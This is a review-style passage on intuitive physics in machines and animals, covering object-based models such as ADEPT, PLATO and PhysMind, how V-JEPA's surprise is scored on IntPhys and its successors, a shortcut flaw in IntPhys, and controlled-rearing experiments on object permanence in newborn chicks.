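The researchers gave the tower model the blocks' true positions with added noise, so it did not need to process images. *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) introduced ADEPT, a model that combines simulation with vision. Spelke and Tenenbaum were among its designers.

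ADEPT takes in video frames, and its perception networks outline each object and estimate its size, position, velocity and rotation. The networks learned to do this from 1,000 computer-generated videos of objects moving without collisions or impossible events. They describe every object as either a large thin slab, which is usually a screen, or an ellipsoid. They discard detail by design, so that a toy rabbit that wasn't in the training videos can still count as an object of roughly the right size.

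The designers built in the rest. ADEPT uses a particle filter, which keeps many possible versions of the scene at once, each weighted by how well it has matched the video so far. At every step, a physics engine moves each version forward with some randomness. The program then compares each version with the new frame, raises the weights of those that match and discards most of those that don't. If a ball has rolled behind a screen, the versions still contain the ball, and its absence from view doesn't count against them because the screen would hide it.

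When the screen comes down on an empty floor, nearly all the versions fit badly. ADEPT computes surprise from that misfit:

surprise = −log(*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … )

Here *w* is the weight of a version of the scene, and *p* is how likely the new observation would be if that version were true. Surprise is about 0.7 when the weighted average is 0.5, and about 6.9 when it is 0.001. The score for a whole video is the highest surprise at any moment in it. The physics engine also allows a very small chance that an object appears, disappears or changes velocity for no reason. Without this, no version would fit after an impossible event, and tracking would fail.

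Several of the test's eight scenarios, including the rotating screen, were copied from infant experiments. Across all eight, ADEPT's surprise score was higher for the impossible video in 79% of matched pairs, where chance is 50%. Three networks that predicted images without representing separate objects scored 47%, 57% and 63%. ADEPT was the only model above chance in every scenario, though one of the others beat it on the longer rotating-screen video by 84% to 73%. Sixty adults rated some of the same videos, and Smith and colleagues found that ADEPT came close to the adults' performance in six of the eight scenarios.

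The model did worst, at 68%, on the scenario in which an object ends up on the wrong side of a solid wall. In one such video, the perception networks located the object correctly, but the program treated the difference from its expected position as a small measurement error because it compared the two positions by straight-line distance and ignored the wall between them. So a model can contain the rule that solid things block one another and still miss a violation of it.

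Smith and colleagues did not test a version of ADEPT without object representations. The networks they compared it with also differed from ADEPT in almost every other respect, including how they made predictions and how much of the past they could use. Two of them worked from pairs of frames and had no lasting memory. ADEPT's advantage could therefore come from its objects, its memory or its built-in physics.

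### PLATO: learned physics for given objects

Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind took a different approach in PLATO, a model they published in 2022. PLATO learns its physics from video but receives each scene already divided into objects.

Each video has 15 small frames, and each frame comes with a set of masks that show which pixels belong to which object. The masks always come in the same order, so they also identify each object from one frame to the next. An encoder learns to compress each object into 16 numbers. A second network, with a separate memory for each object, learns to predict those numbers for the next frame. The designers built in places for eight objects and a component that computes how each object affects every other, but PLATO had to learn how objects move and affect one another from 300,000 two-second training videos. PLATO's surprise is the squared difference between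 the predicted and actual pixels, added up over the video.

The tests covered five expectations, with 5,000 sets of four videos for each. The researchers made the two impossible videos in each set by cutting up the two possible ones and joining the pieces differently. Both kinds of video therefore contain the same frames and the same pairs of neighbouring frames, so a network cannot succeed by spotting one odd frame or one sudden jump. PLATO passed a set if its total surprise was higher for the two impossible videos than for the two possible ones.

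Piloto and colleagues then removed the object structure. They replaced the eight 16-number descriptions with a single 128-number description of the whole scene and trained the resulting "flat" network on the same videos. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs.

| Expectation | PLATO | Flat network |
|---|---|---|
| An object follows a continuous path | 89% | 71% |
| A ball bounces off a block in the right direction | 73% | 69% |
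| A hidden object persists | 68% | 51% |
| Solid objects block one another | 72% | 50% |
| Objects keep their features and places | 66% | 49% |

The flat network was at chance on three of the five tests. Its score for bouncing varied so much between runs that it was not reliably above chance either. The network had as much capacity to describe a scene as PLATO and more parameters for making predictions, so size doesn't explain why it did worse.

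But the flat network also did not receive the masks, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of predicting object by object from the benefit of being given each object's location. Two other results suggest that the masks alone were not enough. PLATO showed no effect when its predictor was untrained, and in earlier work by Ronan Riochet and colleagues, a network that received masks but did not process objects separately also failed.

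PLATO's predictor needed only 28 hours of video to reach 75% on average, but that figure is not directly comparable to an infant's experience. The encoder had already trained on all 300,000 videos, about 167 hours, and PLATO was given masks, so it did not have to do one of the hardest parts of an infant's task. PLATO also did well on three of ADEPT's scenarios without further training, including 97% on one version of the rotating screen, though the researchers had to put some of the masks in a consistent order by hand.

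In preliminary work, the gap between the object-based and flat networks was much smaller when the training videos resembled the tests. This suggests that built-in objects mainly help a network apply what it has learned to unfamiliar events. V-JEPA's later success without built-in objects suggests that broad training might provide some of the same help. ADEPT and PLATO show that object structure is one way to get these expectations, but neither shows that it is necessary. PLATO also shows that object structure can improve a network's performance even when its size and training videos stay the same.

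### Finding the objects

PLATO's object masks came from the software that drew the videos, but camera footage doesn't come with masks. Several methods try to find objects without labels. Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced a widely used one, Slot Attention, in 2020. Its network has a fixed number of "slots", each a list of numbers. Each part of the image divides its influence among the slots over several rounds, so that parts that belong together tend to end up in the same slot. The network then redraws the image from the slots, and training reduces the error in the redrawn image. The network learns without object labels, but its designers still build in the assumption that a scene consists of a small number of separate things.

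Coarse shapes like those ADEPT's designers chose can also arise from training. Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026), in *Towards aligned body representations in vision models*, trained image-segmentation networks of different sizes to outline polygons. They then added a small piece to a polygon and measured how much the outline changed. Like people in an earlier experiment, the networks responded less when the piece lay in a hollow, as if they had already partly filled it in. The effect was weaker in larger networks and after longer training. The match with people depends partly on a threshold that the researchers chose to fit the human data. The networks learned from exact outlines and never had to predict motion, so the result concerns the shape of objects and not their physics.

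### PhysMind: turning a video into a scene that can run

By 2026, general-purpose networks could find objects, estimate depth and reconstruct shapes well enough for researchers to return to ADEPT's approach with far more detail. *PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combined such networks into a system that rebuilds a video as a three-dimensional scene and then simulates it. None of the system's parts were trained on the test videos.

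PhysMind first outlines and tracks every visible object, builds a 3D model of each one and works out its position and orientation in every frame. It then finds the starting speeds, friction, bounciness and relative masses that best reproduce the observed motion. Equations give each object's path between collisions directly, without small time steps. A multimodal language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the question only after these steps are complete. It then decides whether to inspect the scene, continue the simulation, or remove an object and rerun it.

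On CLEVRER, a set of videos of simple objects colliding on a tabletop, PhysMind answered 73% of questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash by itself got 34%, and GPT-5.5, the strongest language model in the comparison, got 67%. PhysMind's lead over GPT-5.5 came from questions about what would have happened without one of the objects, where it scored 71% to GPT-5.5's 51%. On questions about what would happen next, PhysMind scored 67% and GPT-5.5 scored 86%. Yang and colleagues also gave the language model the reconstructed paths without letting it run the scene. On a sample of 100 videos, this reduced accuracy on the questions about removed objects from 72% to 16%, but barely changed accuracy on prediction.

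Physion++ is a harder test, in which the system must infer a hidden property from how an object moves. For example, a ball's first collision shows how heavy an object is, and then a curtain comes down while the objects are rearranged. The system must then predict whether a red object will touch a yellow one. The scenes come in matched pairs that have the same layout at the start of the prediction phase but differ in the hidden property and therefore in the outcome. The system gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both scenes.

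| System | Single scenes correct | Matched pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48.96% | 22.92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.56% | 14.59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.07% | 22.40% |
| PhysMind | 59.64% | 27.09% |

PhysMind is about 11 points above random guessing on single scenes but only four points above it on pairs. It got 229 of the 384 scenes and 52 of the 192 pairs right, while random guessing got 44 pairs right. A system that gives the same answer to both scenes in a pair always gets exactly one right, so these totals imply that PhysMind gave the same answer in 125 pairs, about two thirds of them. In the other 67 pairs, it got both scenes right 52 times. It seems to use the hidden property correctly when the property changes its answer, but usually the property makes no difference. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5, which has no explicit scene to run, was right in 43 of the 55 pairs where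 its answers differed, an almost identical rate.

Much of the remaining difficulty is in extracting the objects from the video. Yang and colleagues traced 117 of PhysMind's errors on CLEVRER to their earliest visible cause, and 92% arose while it was building the scene. Some outlines merged two objects or covered only part of one, some collisions had the wrong timing, and some objects were visible too briefly for PhysMind to fit their motion.

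## Networks that learn by predicting video, and how their surprise is scored

ADEPT, PLATO and PhysMind all work with separate objects. Their designers either built these objects in or used other networks to find them. Most vision networks have no such structure and learn only from their training images or videos.

### What a network can learn from still images

A network that learns to label photographs outputs a category, such as "ball", but its internal features also carry information about outlines and distances. Researchers check this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the features while the network is kept fixed. In 2024, Mohamed El Banani and colleagues reported that the features of the best image networks represent how far away surfaces are and which way they face. But the features for one spot on an object often stopped matching when the camera moved a long way around the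 object.

Early image networks relied heavily on texture. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two, their answer matched the shape about 96% of the time. For a standard network, ResNet-50, the figure was about 22%. It rose to 81% when the researchers trained the network on photographs repainted in random styles, which made texture uninformative. The reliance on texture therefore came largely from the training images. Larger networks and datasets have closed most of the gap with people, and by 2023 the answers of a Google network with 22 billion weights matched the shape 87% of the time.

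Such a network takes in one frame at a time, so recognising shapes well does not help it with the hidden ball. Its output for a frame showing the screen is the same whether or not a ball has rolled behind the screen. The later frame of a bare table is ordinary by itself and impossible only given the earlier frames. A program could compare an image network's features from one frame to the next, but that would only measure how much the picture had changed, and possible events change the picture too.

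### How V-JEPA learns

Adrien Bardes and colleagues introduced V-JEPA (Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture) in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024). They found that large image networks fell short on tasks that depend on fine details of motion, where V-JEPA did well. Garrido and colleagues trained their versions in these steps:

1. The training program takes a three-second clip of 16 frames and cuts it into 1,568 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long.
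2. It hides large blocks of the picture. Each block stays hidden in the same place for the whole clip, so the network can't fill it in by copying from the frame before or after.
3. The encoder turns the visible patches into features, from which the predictor guesses those of the hidden patches.
4. A second copy of the encoder, called the target encoder, processes the complete clip and supplies the features that the predictor should have guessed.
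5. The program measures the difference between the two sets of features and adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce it.

The target encoder helps prevent a failure that researchers call collapse, in which the encoder gives every patch the same features. The predictor can then predict the features perfectly, but they are useless. After each step, the program moves the target encoder's weights a small fraction of the way towards the encoder's, starting at 0.2%. It does not adjust them directly to reduce the error.

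In training, V-JEPA never has to predict the future from the past alone, because the hidden blocks extend through the whole clip. Garrido and colleagues also tried hiding the last quarter of each clip, which is closer to what the network has to do in a test of surprise. The network trained this way did slightly worse on IntPhys. Hiding random patches instead of blocks lowered the score by only about five percentage points. They concluded that the exact prediction task matters less than having the network predict features instead of pixels.

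### From prediction error to a score

Before each prediction, the trained network sees a few frames, called the context. Its surprise at time *t* is the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual features, ignoring their signs:

*S*(*t*) = |*p*₁ − *a*₁| + |*p*₂ − *a*₂| + |*p*₃ − *a*₃| + …

Here the *p*s are the predicted features, and the *a*s are the features that the target encoder computes from the actual frames. The program then moves forward two frames and repeats the calculation. The video's overall score is either the average or the highest of these values.

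Suppose the features are just three numbers. A ball has rolled behind a screen, the screen is about to fall, and the predictor outputs (0.8, 0.2, 0.5). In the possible video, the ball is there and the actual features are (0.7, 0.3, 0.4), so the surprise is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. In the impossible video, the ball is gone and the features are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), so the surprise is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9.

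In the other two videos in the set, nothing goes behind the screen. The invented numbers below give the surprise at three moments in each video.

| Video | Start | Screen up | Screen falls | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball goes in, ball is there (possible) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ball goes in, table is bare (impossible) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Nothing goes in, table is bare (possible) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
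| Nothing goes in, ball is there (impossible) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The same surprise values can count as a success or a failure, depending on the scoring rule. Pairwise scoring compares the network's average surprise for two videos with the same beginning. In this example, the average is higher for the impossible video in both pairs, so the network scores two out of two.

When videos are scored singly instead of in pairs, one threshold has to work for all of them. No threshold on average surprise works here, because a possible video averages 0.4 and an impossible one averages 0.3. The moving ball is hard to predict, which raises the average of any video that contains it. A threshold of 0.65 on the highest values would classify all four videos correctly. Garrido and colleagues also found in real results that the average worked better for pairs and the highest value worked better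 for single videos.

Ronan Riochet and colleagues introduced the test in *IntPhys* (2018) and used two further measures. The first, which PLATO's designers later used, compares the total score of the two possible videos in each set with that of the two impossible ones, so a large difference in one pair can make up for an error in the other. The second compares each impossible video with each possible one across the whole test and calculates how often the impossible one scores worse. This rates single videos without fixing a threshold.

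The strictest rule requires both possible videos in a set to score better than both impossible ones. The network in the example fails because 0.4 is higher than 0.3. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) used this rule to score trained probes.

| Scoring rule | Score from guessing | Example, using averages |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 50% | both pairs correct |
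| Single video, one threshold | 50% | at most three of four correct |
| Sum over the set | 50% | correct |
| Both possible videos beat both impossible ones | 17% | wrong |

The last figure follows from the six ways to choose which two of four videos get the lowest surprise, only one of which is right. A score of 50% is therefore equal to chance under the pairwise rule but three times chance under the strictest one.

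The real differences are much smaller than the invented ones. On the object-permanence videos in IntPhys, V-JEPA's average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. Any other slight difference between the two videos could easily outweigh this gap.

### Why the videos come in sets of four

A network might find one outcome harder to predict than another for reasons unrelated to physics. To control for this, some tests use sets of four videos, two possible and two impossible. *Is AI smarter than an infant?* describes an example from InfLevel, a test that Weihs and Kembhavi developed with psychologists who study infants, using videos of real objects. A person drops a pen into a cup. The pen should stay in the cup if it has a bottom and fall through if the bottom has been cut out. The two impossible videos swap these outcomes. A network that is always more surprised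 by a falling pen gets one pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%.

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) found this kind of error in V-JEPA 2, a larger successor to V-JEPA. Its rendered videos showed a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In both settings, the sphere either stopped at platform height or kept falling. V-JEPA 2's average surprise was higher when the sphere stopped, whether or not the platform was there. The gap scenes alone would have suggested that the model has learned that unsupported things fall, but the platform scenes make that explanation very unlikely.

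Hristov and colleagues also chose a single surprise threshold using one set of scenes and applied it to new ones. It wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos as impossible, including every one in which the sphere landed on the platform. Accuracy averaged over possible and impossible videos was 54%, slightly above chance, but a warning system with that many false alarms would be useless.

### How the choice of settings can flatter a model

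Before testing a network, researchers must decide how many frames it sees, how far apart the frames are and how far ahead it predicts. If they try several settings on the test videos and report only the best result, the score will be too high. For example, IntPhys 2, a harder test that Meta released in 2025, has 506 pairs in its main set. A program that guesses will usually score within a few points of 50%, but the best of 12 independent guessing programs will score about 53.6% on average. Runs of one network give similar answers, so choosing the best usually raises the score by less, but the gain still matters when scores are close to chance.

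Garrido and colleagues chose the best of several context lengths separately for each property. They said they did this to measure the most each network could achieve, and noted that infants aren't told which principle an experiment tests. They also reported that V-JEPA performed almost as well when they used a context of two frames for every property.

A later result seems to conflict with that. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports that the original V-JEPA, also tested with a fixed context of two frames, scored 50.7% on 2,048 pairs from GRASP, a set of simulated videos. Garrido and colleagues had reported 66%. The two tests may have used different versions of the network, so the choice of context might not explain the whole difference. A new version that also learned from physical measurements over time scored 57.8%.

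### What Garrido and colleagues found

With the best settings for each property, the largest V-JEPA scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, far below its 98% on IntPhys. VideoMAEv2, which learns in a similar way but predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did two multimodal language models from 2024.

Garrido and colleagues compared five trained copies of a smaller V-JEPA with 20 untrained networks, which show what a network can score from the videos' surface features alone. The table lists the properties on which training made a reliable difference.

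| Test | Property | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | object permanence | 86% | 51% |
| IntPhys | continuity | 86% | 51% |
| IntPhys | constant shape | 84% | 52% |
| GRASP | object permanence | 71% | 54% |
| GRASP | continuity | 65% | 55% |
| GRASP | support | 98% | 58% |
| GRASP | gravity | 75% | 55% |
| GRASP | inertia | 62% | 54% |
| InfLevel | object permanence | 72% | 53% |

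Training made no reliable difference to V-JEPA's performance on solidity, collisions or constant colour in GRASP, or on solidity or gravity in InfLevel. This pattern is odd for core knowledge, because V-JEPA improved on gravity and inertia, which Spelke leaves out of the object system, but not on solidity, which she includes.

The two InfLevel failures are weak evidence about whether V-JEPA has learned physics. Each of those videos starts by showing whether, for example, a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds at a time, so it no longer has this information when the object drops. Scores rose when Garrido and colleagues relabelled the videos as if every container were intact, but they also rose for untrained networks, so the videos in each relabelled pair probably differed in ways unrelated to physics.

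That explanation doesn't apply to the failures on GRASP. Garrido and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA processes too few frames per second to follow a collision, or that its training videos show too few collisions. They also raise the possibility that a learner has to handle objects itself.

They then varied the training videos. A network trained only on short clips of people moving objects scored almost at chance on IntPhys. One trained on clips of human activities did better, and one trained on online tutorials did best. The tutorials were also by far the largest collection, with 15 years of video compared with three months for the other two together. But quantity was not the main reason the tutorials worked best, since V-JEPA needed only 128 hours of them to score well above chance. Even a small version of the network, with 115 million weights, scored above 85%.

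Garrido and colleagues conclude that core knowledge need not be hardwired. Because V-JEPA has no built-in objects, their conclusion holds for any expectation the network really learned. The evidence for how many expectations it learned depends heavily on IntPhys, the test on which it scored highest and the only one used to compare training data and network sizes.

### The flaw in IntPhys

In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) report a shortcut in IntPhys that they found while testing their own networks. The impossible videos in IntPhys were made by joining the beginning of one possible video to the end of another. Each video has its own faint grain, a variation of one or two brightness levels out of 255, and the grain changes at the join. People don't notice the change, but a computer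 can detect it. If the event happens behind a screen, the grain changes seconds before the screen falls and reveals anything impossible.

Villar-Corrales and colleagues wrote a simple detector that finds the first frame where the two videos in a pair differ and picks the one whose background changes more at that point. It has no information about objects or motion, yet it identified the impossible video in 99.8% of 6,480 pairs. Using sets of four videos doesn't remove this cue, because only the impossible videos contain a join. Untrained networks scored about 51% on videos with the same flaw, but this doesn't rule out that trained networks use the cue, because training may be what makes a network sensitive to the change in grain.

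The researchers repaired the videos by copying pixels from the possible video into the impossible one wherever the two were almost identical. Most networks' scores fell sharply. The "huge" version of V-JEPA 2 went from 87% to 69%, and V-JEPA 2.1, a 2026 successor, went from 92% to 65%. Villar-Corrales and colleagues did not run the original V-JEPA on the repaired videos, so nobody knows how much of its 98% came from the grain. The same doubt applies to the results on network size and the 128 hours of training video.

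After the repair, V-JEPA 2 still scored 83% on continuity and 72% on object permanence, where guessing would almost always give between 48% and 52%. On constant shape it scored 53%, barely above that range. V-JEPA also scored 72% on object permanence in InfLevel, which has no computer-generated grain. This too suggests that it learned something about objects that go out of sight. The continuity and object permanence scores are well above chance, but they don't support the 98% figure.

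### Surprise in the wrong place

A network can also get a pair right because of prediction errors in an unrelated part of the picture. To check for this, Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the frames and patches in PLATO's test videos where each violation becomes visible. They then compared the surprise in those patches with the surprise over the whole picture. For one small V-JEPA, trained on video from young children's head-mounted cameras, the two measures gave different answers for 43 of 150 pairs (29%) early in training, when the network got fewer than half of the pairs right by either measure. By the end of training, they differed on about 11%.

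The differences were larger for some individual properties. Another V-JEPA trained on children's video scored about 80% on continuity when Xu and Cai counted surprise across the whole picture, but only 54% when they counted it just where the violation happened, so most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture. The original V-JEPA's score rose from about 68% to 73%, which is better evidence that it responds to the event itself.

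Other changes affect surprise without breaking any physical law. Hristov and colleagues took videos of colliding and sliding objects and replaced stretches of them with a single repeated frame. V-JEPA 2 had higher average surprise for these frozen versions than for the originals, even though it is physically possible for an object to stay still. Shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered surprise slightly. In both tests, the network could see the frames it had to predict while encoding the context, so the results may not hold in tests where it sees only earlier frames.

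The results also depend on which encoder layer supplies the features. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), Sonia Joseph and colleagues measured V-JEPA 2's surprise at different layers. On IntPhys, the middle layers separated possible from impossible videos better than the final layers, which researchers normally use.

### IntPhys 2

Meta's researchers had decided that IntPhys was too easy before anyone reported the flaw. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a replacement with 1,416 videos in realistic settings. It covers object permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (objects keep their shape and surface). In one set of four videos, a silver ball rolls down a path that either has a brick in the way or is clear. In the possible videos, the ball changes course at the brick and rolls straight on when the path is clear. In the impossible videos,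 it rolls straight on despite the brick and changes course on the clear path.

The new videos hide objects in more natural ways. In many of them the camera turns away and then back, as a person might turn their head, and objects stay out of sight for longer than in earlier tests. The main set has 253 scenes at three levels of difficulty. Another 86 scenes form a held-out set, for which the researchers released the videos but not the answers.

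| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Cosmos (predicts future video) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| People | not tested here | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The networks had an easier task than the people, who rated one video at a time without a partner to compare it with. Three people rated each video, and the majority rating counted. The networks' main-set scores are also the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. V-JEPA's 53.8% is almost exactly what the best of 12 programs guessing at random would get. V-JEPA 2's 57.5% is too high to explain that way, but later tests haven't matched it. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reports 52% for the same network. Villar-Corrales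 and colleagues got 53.8% when they chose the settings on a small separate set of scenes that Bordes and colleagues provide for this purpose.

Bordes and colleagues think the need for longer memory is one important reason for the low scores. Camera movement alone can't explain them, because the networks did no better when the camera stayed still. They scored close to chance even on the easy scenes, which have plain surroundings and brightly coloured shapes. Part of the drop from 98.3% to 53.8% may be due to harder videos, and part is probably due to the loss of the clue in the grain, which was a flaw in IntPhys.

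Su and colleagues plotted surprise over time and saw that the curves for the possible and impossible videos in a pair were nearly identical, so small, irrelevant differences could decide which video had the higher average. A single result near 50% is therefore hard to interpret. The network's surprise may not have risen at the violation, or it may have risen too little to affect the average.

### Scores up to late 2026

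Newer networks of this kind have not done better on IntPhys 2. The next table gives pairwise scores from Villar-Corrales and colleagues, who tested the released V-JEPA networks and two of their own, JEP-AV and AVJ-WM. JEP-AV learns from video and sound together, and AVJ-WM uses its features to predict what comes next. The last row gives the range in which a guessing program would score 95% of the time.

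| Network | IntPhys, original | IntPhys, repaired | InfLevel, continuity | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, huge | 87.3% | 69.4% | 63.4% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2, giant | 64.3% | 64.7% | 45.4% | 51.8% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 92.4% | 64.6% | 80.6% | 47.2% |
| JEP-AV, large | 98.4% | 69.3% | 78.1% | 50.0% |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4% | 70.8% | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Guessing | 49–51% | 49–51% | 47–53% | 46–54% |

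Every score on IntPhys 2 was within the range for guessing. So were all the networks' scores for solidity and gravity on InfLevel, though those tests depend on remembering the start of the video. The "giant" V-JEPA 2 did worse than the smaller "huge" version on all four tests, so these results don't support the idea that size alone will solve the problem.

InfLevel's continuity videos are the clearest sign of progress. They come in pairs, and a covered object is either still there or gone when the cover comes off, so Garrido and colleagues count them as a test of object permanence. V-JEPA 2.1 got about 81% of the pairs right, although it was at chance on IntPhys 2. Its success with hidden objects seems limited to simple scenes filmed with a fixed camera.

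Multimodal language models have moved ahead on IntPhys 2. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 77.4% and Gemini-4 Argon 74.6%, judging each video on its own instead of comparing it with a matching one. These models answer in words, so their scores measure what they can report about a video, not how well they predict its next frames.

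## Newborn chicks, children's head cameras and what must be inborn

By five months, an infant has been awake for more than a thousand hours and has seen many things go out of sight and come back. So when infants look longer at the rotating screen's impossible event, researchers can't tell whether they learned that hidden objects persist or expected it without having to learn it. To find out, researchers need to know everything a learner has seen. Some raise newborn animals in surroundings they control completely. Others record what children see, train networks on the recordings and test how much they learn.

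### Raising a chick in a controlled world

In controlled rearing, the experimenter decides everything an animal sees as it grows up. This would be unethical with human babies, and rodents raised in the dark do not develop a normal visual cortex. Chicks are well suited to the method because they walk and feed themselves soon after hatching (Versace and Vallortigara's 2015 review, *Origins of Knowledge: Insights from Precocial Species*). They also imprint, becoming attached to the first conspicuous object they see and trying to stay near it, so an experimenter can hide that object and watch where the chick goes.

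Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, raised each newly hatched chick alone with a small object. The chicks first got used to rejoining the object after it moved behind one of two identical screens. In the test, the two screens differed in slant, height or width, and only one could have concealed the object. For example, a screen lying flat on the floor would leave no room for the object under it. The chicks consistently chose the screen that could hide the object, even if they had never been able to touch or peck at it.

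To do this, a chick must expect the hidden object to still exist and to take up space. Infants who are surprised by the rotating screen must have the same expectation. The chicks had learned in training that a vanished object can be found behind a screen. But the training screens were identical, so the chicks could not have learned from them which slants, heights or widths could hide the object.

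Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, also kept chicks from seeing an object become hidden. They hatched eight chicks in darkness, used night-vision goggles to carry them to their chambers, and raised each one alone between two monitors. For four days, the only object the monitors showed was a red, three-lobed shape that moved around a virtual room, and nothing ever passed in front of it. They fed the chicks loose grain because a heap of it doesn't keep a fixed shape as an object does.

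A computer ran the tests over the next six days. When the chick walked up to the object, two virtual screens rose from the floor on either side of it. In some trials, the object then moved behind one of the screens. In others, a screen slid across to cover the object, then slid back with the object still behind it. The object stayed hidden for two minutes while software tracked which screen the chick stayed near.

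In a second experiment, eight other chicks spent their first four days watching an object go behind screens thousands of times. For four of them, the object always reappeared from behind the screen it had gone behind. For the other four, it always reappeared from behind the opposite screen, which no continuous path could explain. The object's location was equally predictable in both cases. In the test, the screens stayed up, so the chicks never found out where the object was.

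The table shows how strongly the chicks preferred the screen that would hide a continuously moving object. The effect size is the average preference over two minutes divided by its spread across chicks. The last column gives the number of chicks that reliably preferred that screen in the first minute.

| First four days | Test | Effect size | Chicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hiding | object moves behind a screen | 2.3 | 8 of 8 |
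| No hiding | screen covers the object and moves back | 1.5 | 7 of 8 |
| Object returns from the same screen | object moves behind a screen | 2.3 | 4 of 4 |
| Object returns from the opposite screen | object moves behind a screen | 2.0 | 4 of 4 |

These effects are far larger than the average effect of 0.29 in infant looking-time studies, but the two are not comparable because each chick's score averages hundreds of trials, which removes most of the random variation. The averaged scores also don't show what a chick did the first time it saw something disappear.

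Wood and colleagues, including Spelke, concluded that object permanence develops before hatching and persists despite evidence against it. The first experiment supports the claim that chicks do not need to see things hidden and revealed. The second is harder to interpret because a chick could pass by going to wherever its companion vanished, without expecting it to still be there. That rule would fail in the first experiment when a screen covered the object in the middle of the room and carried it away, but the chicks in the second experiment did not take this harder test. The second experiment also had no comparison group learning an equally arbitrary rule that did not break continuity, so the chicks may simply be poor at learning arbitrary rules.

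Experience still matters, however. All the chicks in the first experiment had spent four days watching an object move smoothly in plain view. According to Wood and colleagues, the earlier paper *Using automated controlled rearing to explore the origins of object permanence* (Prasad, Wood and Wood, 2019) found that chicks raised with an object whose visible path is jerky or broken develop impaired object permanence. Hidden jumps had no such effect. So chicks may need to see continuous motion to develop object permanence, but not to see an object come out from behind a screen.

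### Weaker results with looking time

The chick experiment closest to the infant method gave much less consistent results. Szabó, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022), in *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects*, measured how long eight-day-old chicks looked when a screen fell. In the first experiment, 27 chicks saw an empty space behind the screen. They looked for an average of 15.4 seconds when the object should have been there and 12.7 seconds when they had seen it leave. The difference was in the predicted direction but was not reliable (p = 0.078). Another 28 chicks saw an object behind the screen. They looked for 12.9 seconds when it should not have been there and 14.6 seconds when they expected it.

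The researchers also recorded which eye the chicks used. A chick's eyes are on the sides of its head, and earlier studies had linked using the left eye with inspecting something new. On a scale from −1 (right eye only) to 1 (left eye only), 81 chicks in three experiments averaged 0.12 after an unexpected appearance and −0.05 after an expected one (p = 0.014). In one of these experiments, the object that appeared was a different colour from the one that had left, so the chicks were not just reacting to a familiar object in the wrong place.

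But the difference came almost entirely from females, who averaged 0.18 and −0.16, while males averaged 0.07 and 0.03. Szabó and colleagues suggest that males may have paid less attention to a familiar companion. That is possible, but earlier studies had found sex differences in eye use in both directions, so this one adds little support for the idea that chicks represent absence. The chicks also didn't show the predicted left-eye preference when an object unexpectedly vanished.

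Chicks also fail some search tests. According to *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on chicken cognition, they have difficulty using the direction a ball was moving to predict where it will stop once hidden. They often do better when the hidden object is a companion, so strong attachment to the object may partly explain the high scores in the rearing experiments.

### What human newborns do

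Human newborns can't walk, so researchers mostly study what they prefer to look at. Versace and Vallortigara describe how newborn babies and newly hatched chicks are both drawn to face-like patterns, to dots that move like the joints of a walking animal, and to objects that start moving by themselves. Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara (2010), in *Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks*, found the last of these preferences in chicks with no earlier visual experience. Such preferences could help a newborn find its carers, but they don't require any expectations about objects hidden behind a screen.

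Evidence about hidden parts of objects gives less support to the idea that babies start with complete object knowledge. In 1990, Alan Slater and colleagues gave newborns the test in which a rod moves behind a block. Unlike four-month-olds, the newborns then looked longer at the whole rod than at the broken one, as if they had seen two separate pieces. In 2006, Eloisa Valenza and colleagues found that newborns could see a single rod if it jumped between positions instead of moving smoothly. Bremner and colleagues argue that young infants need a combination of visual cues to perceive that an object persists. On that view, newborns may fail because they cannot yet see the motion well enough, rather than because they have no way of joining the pieces.

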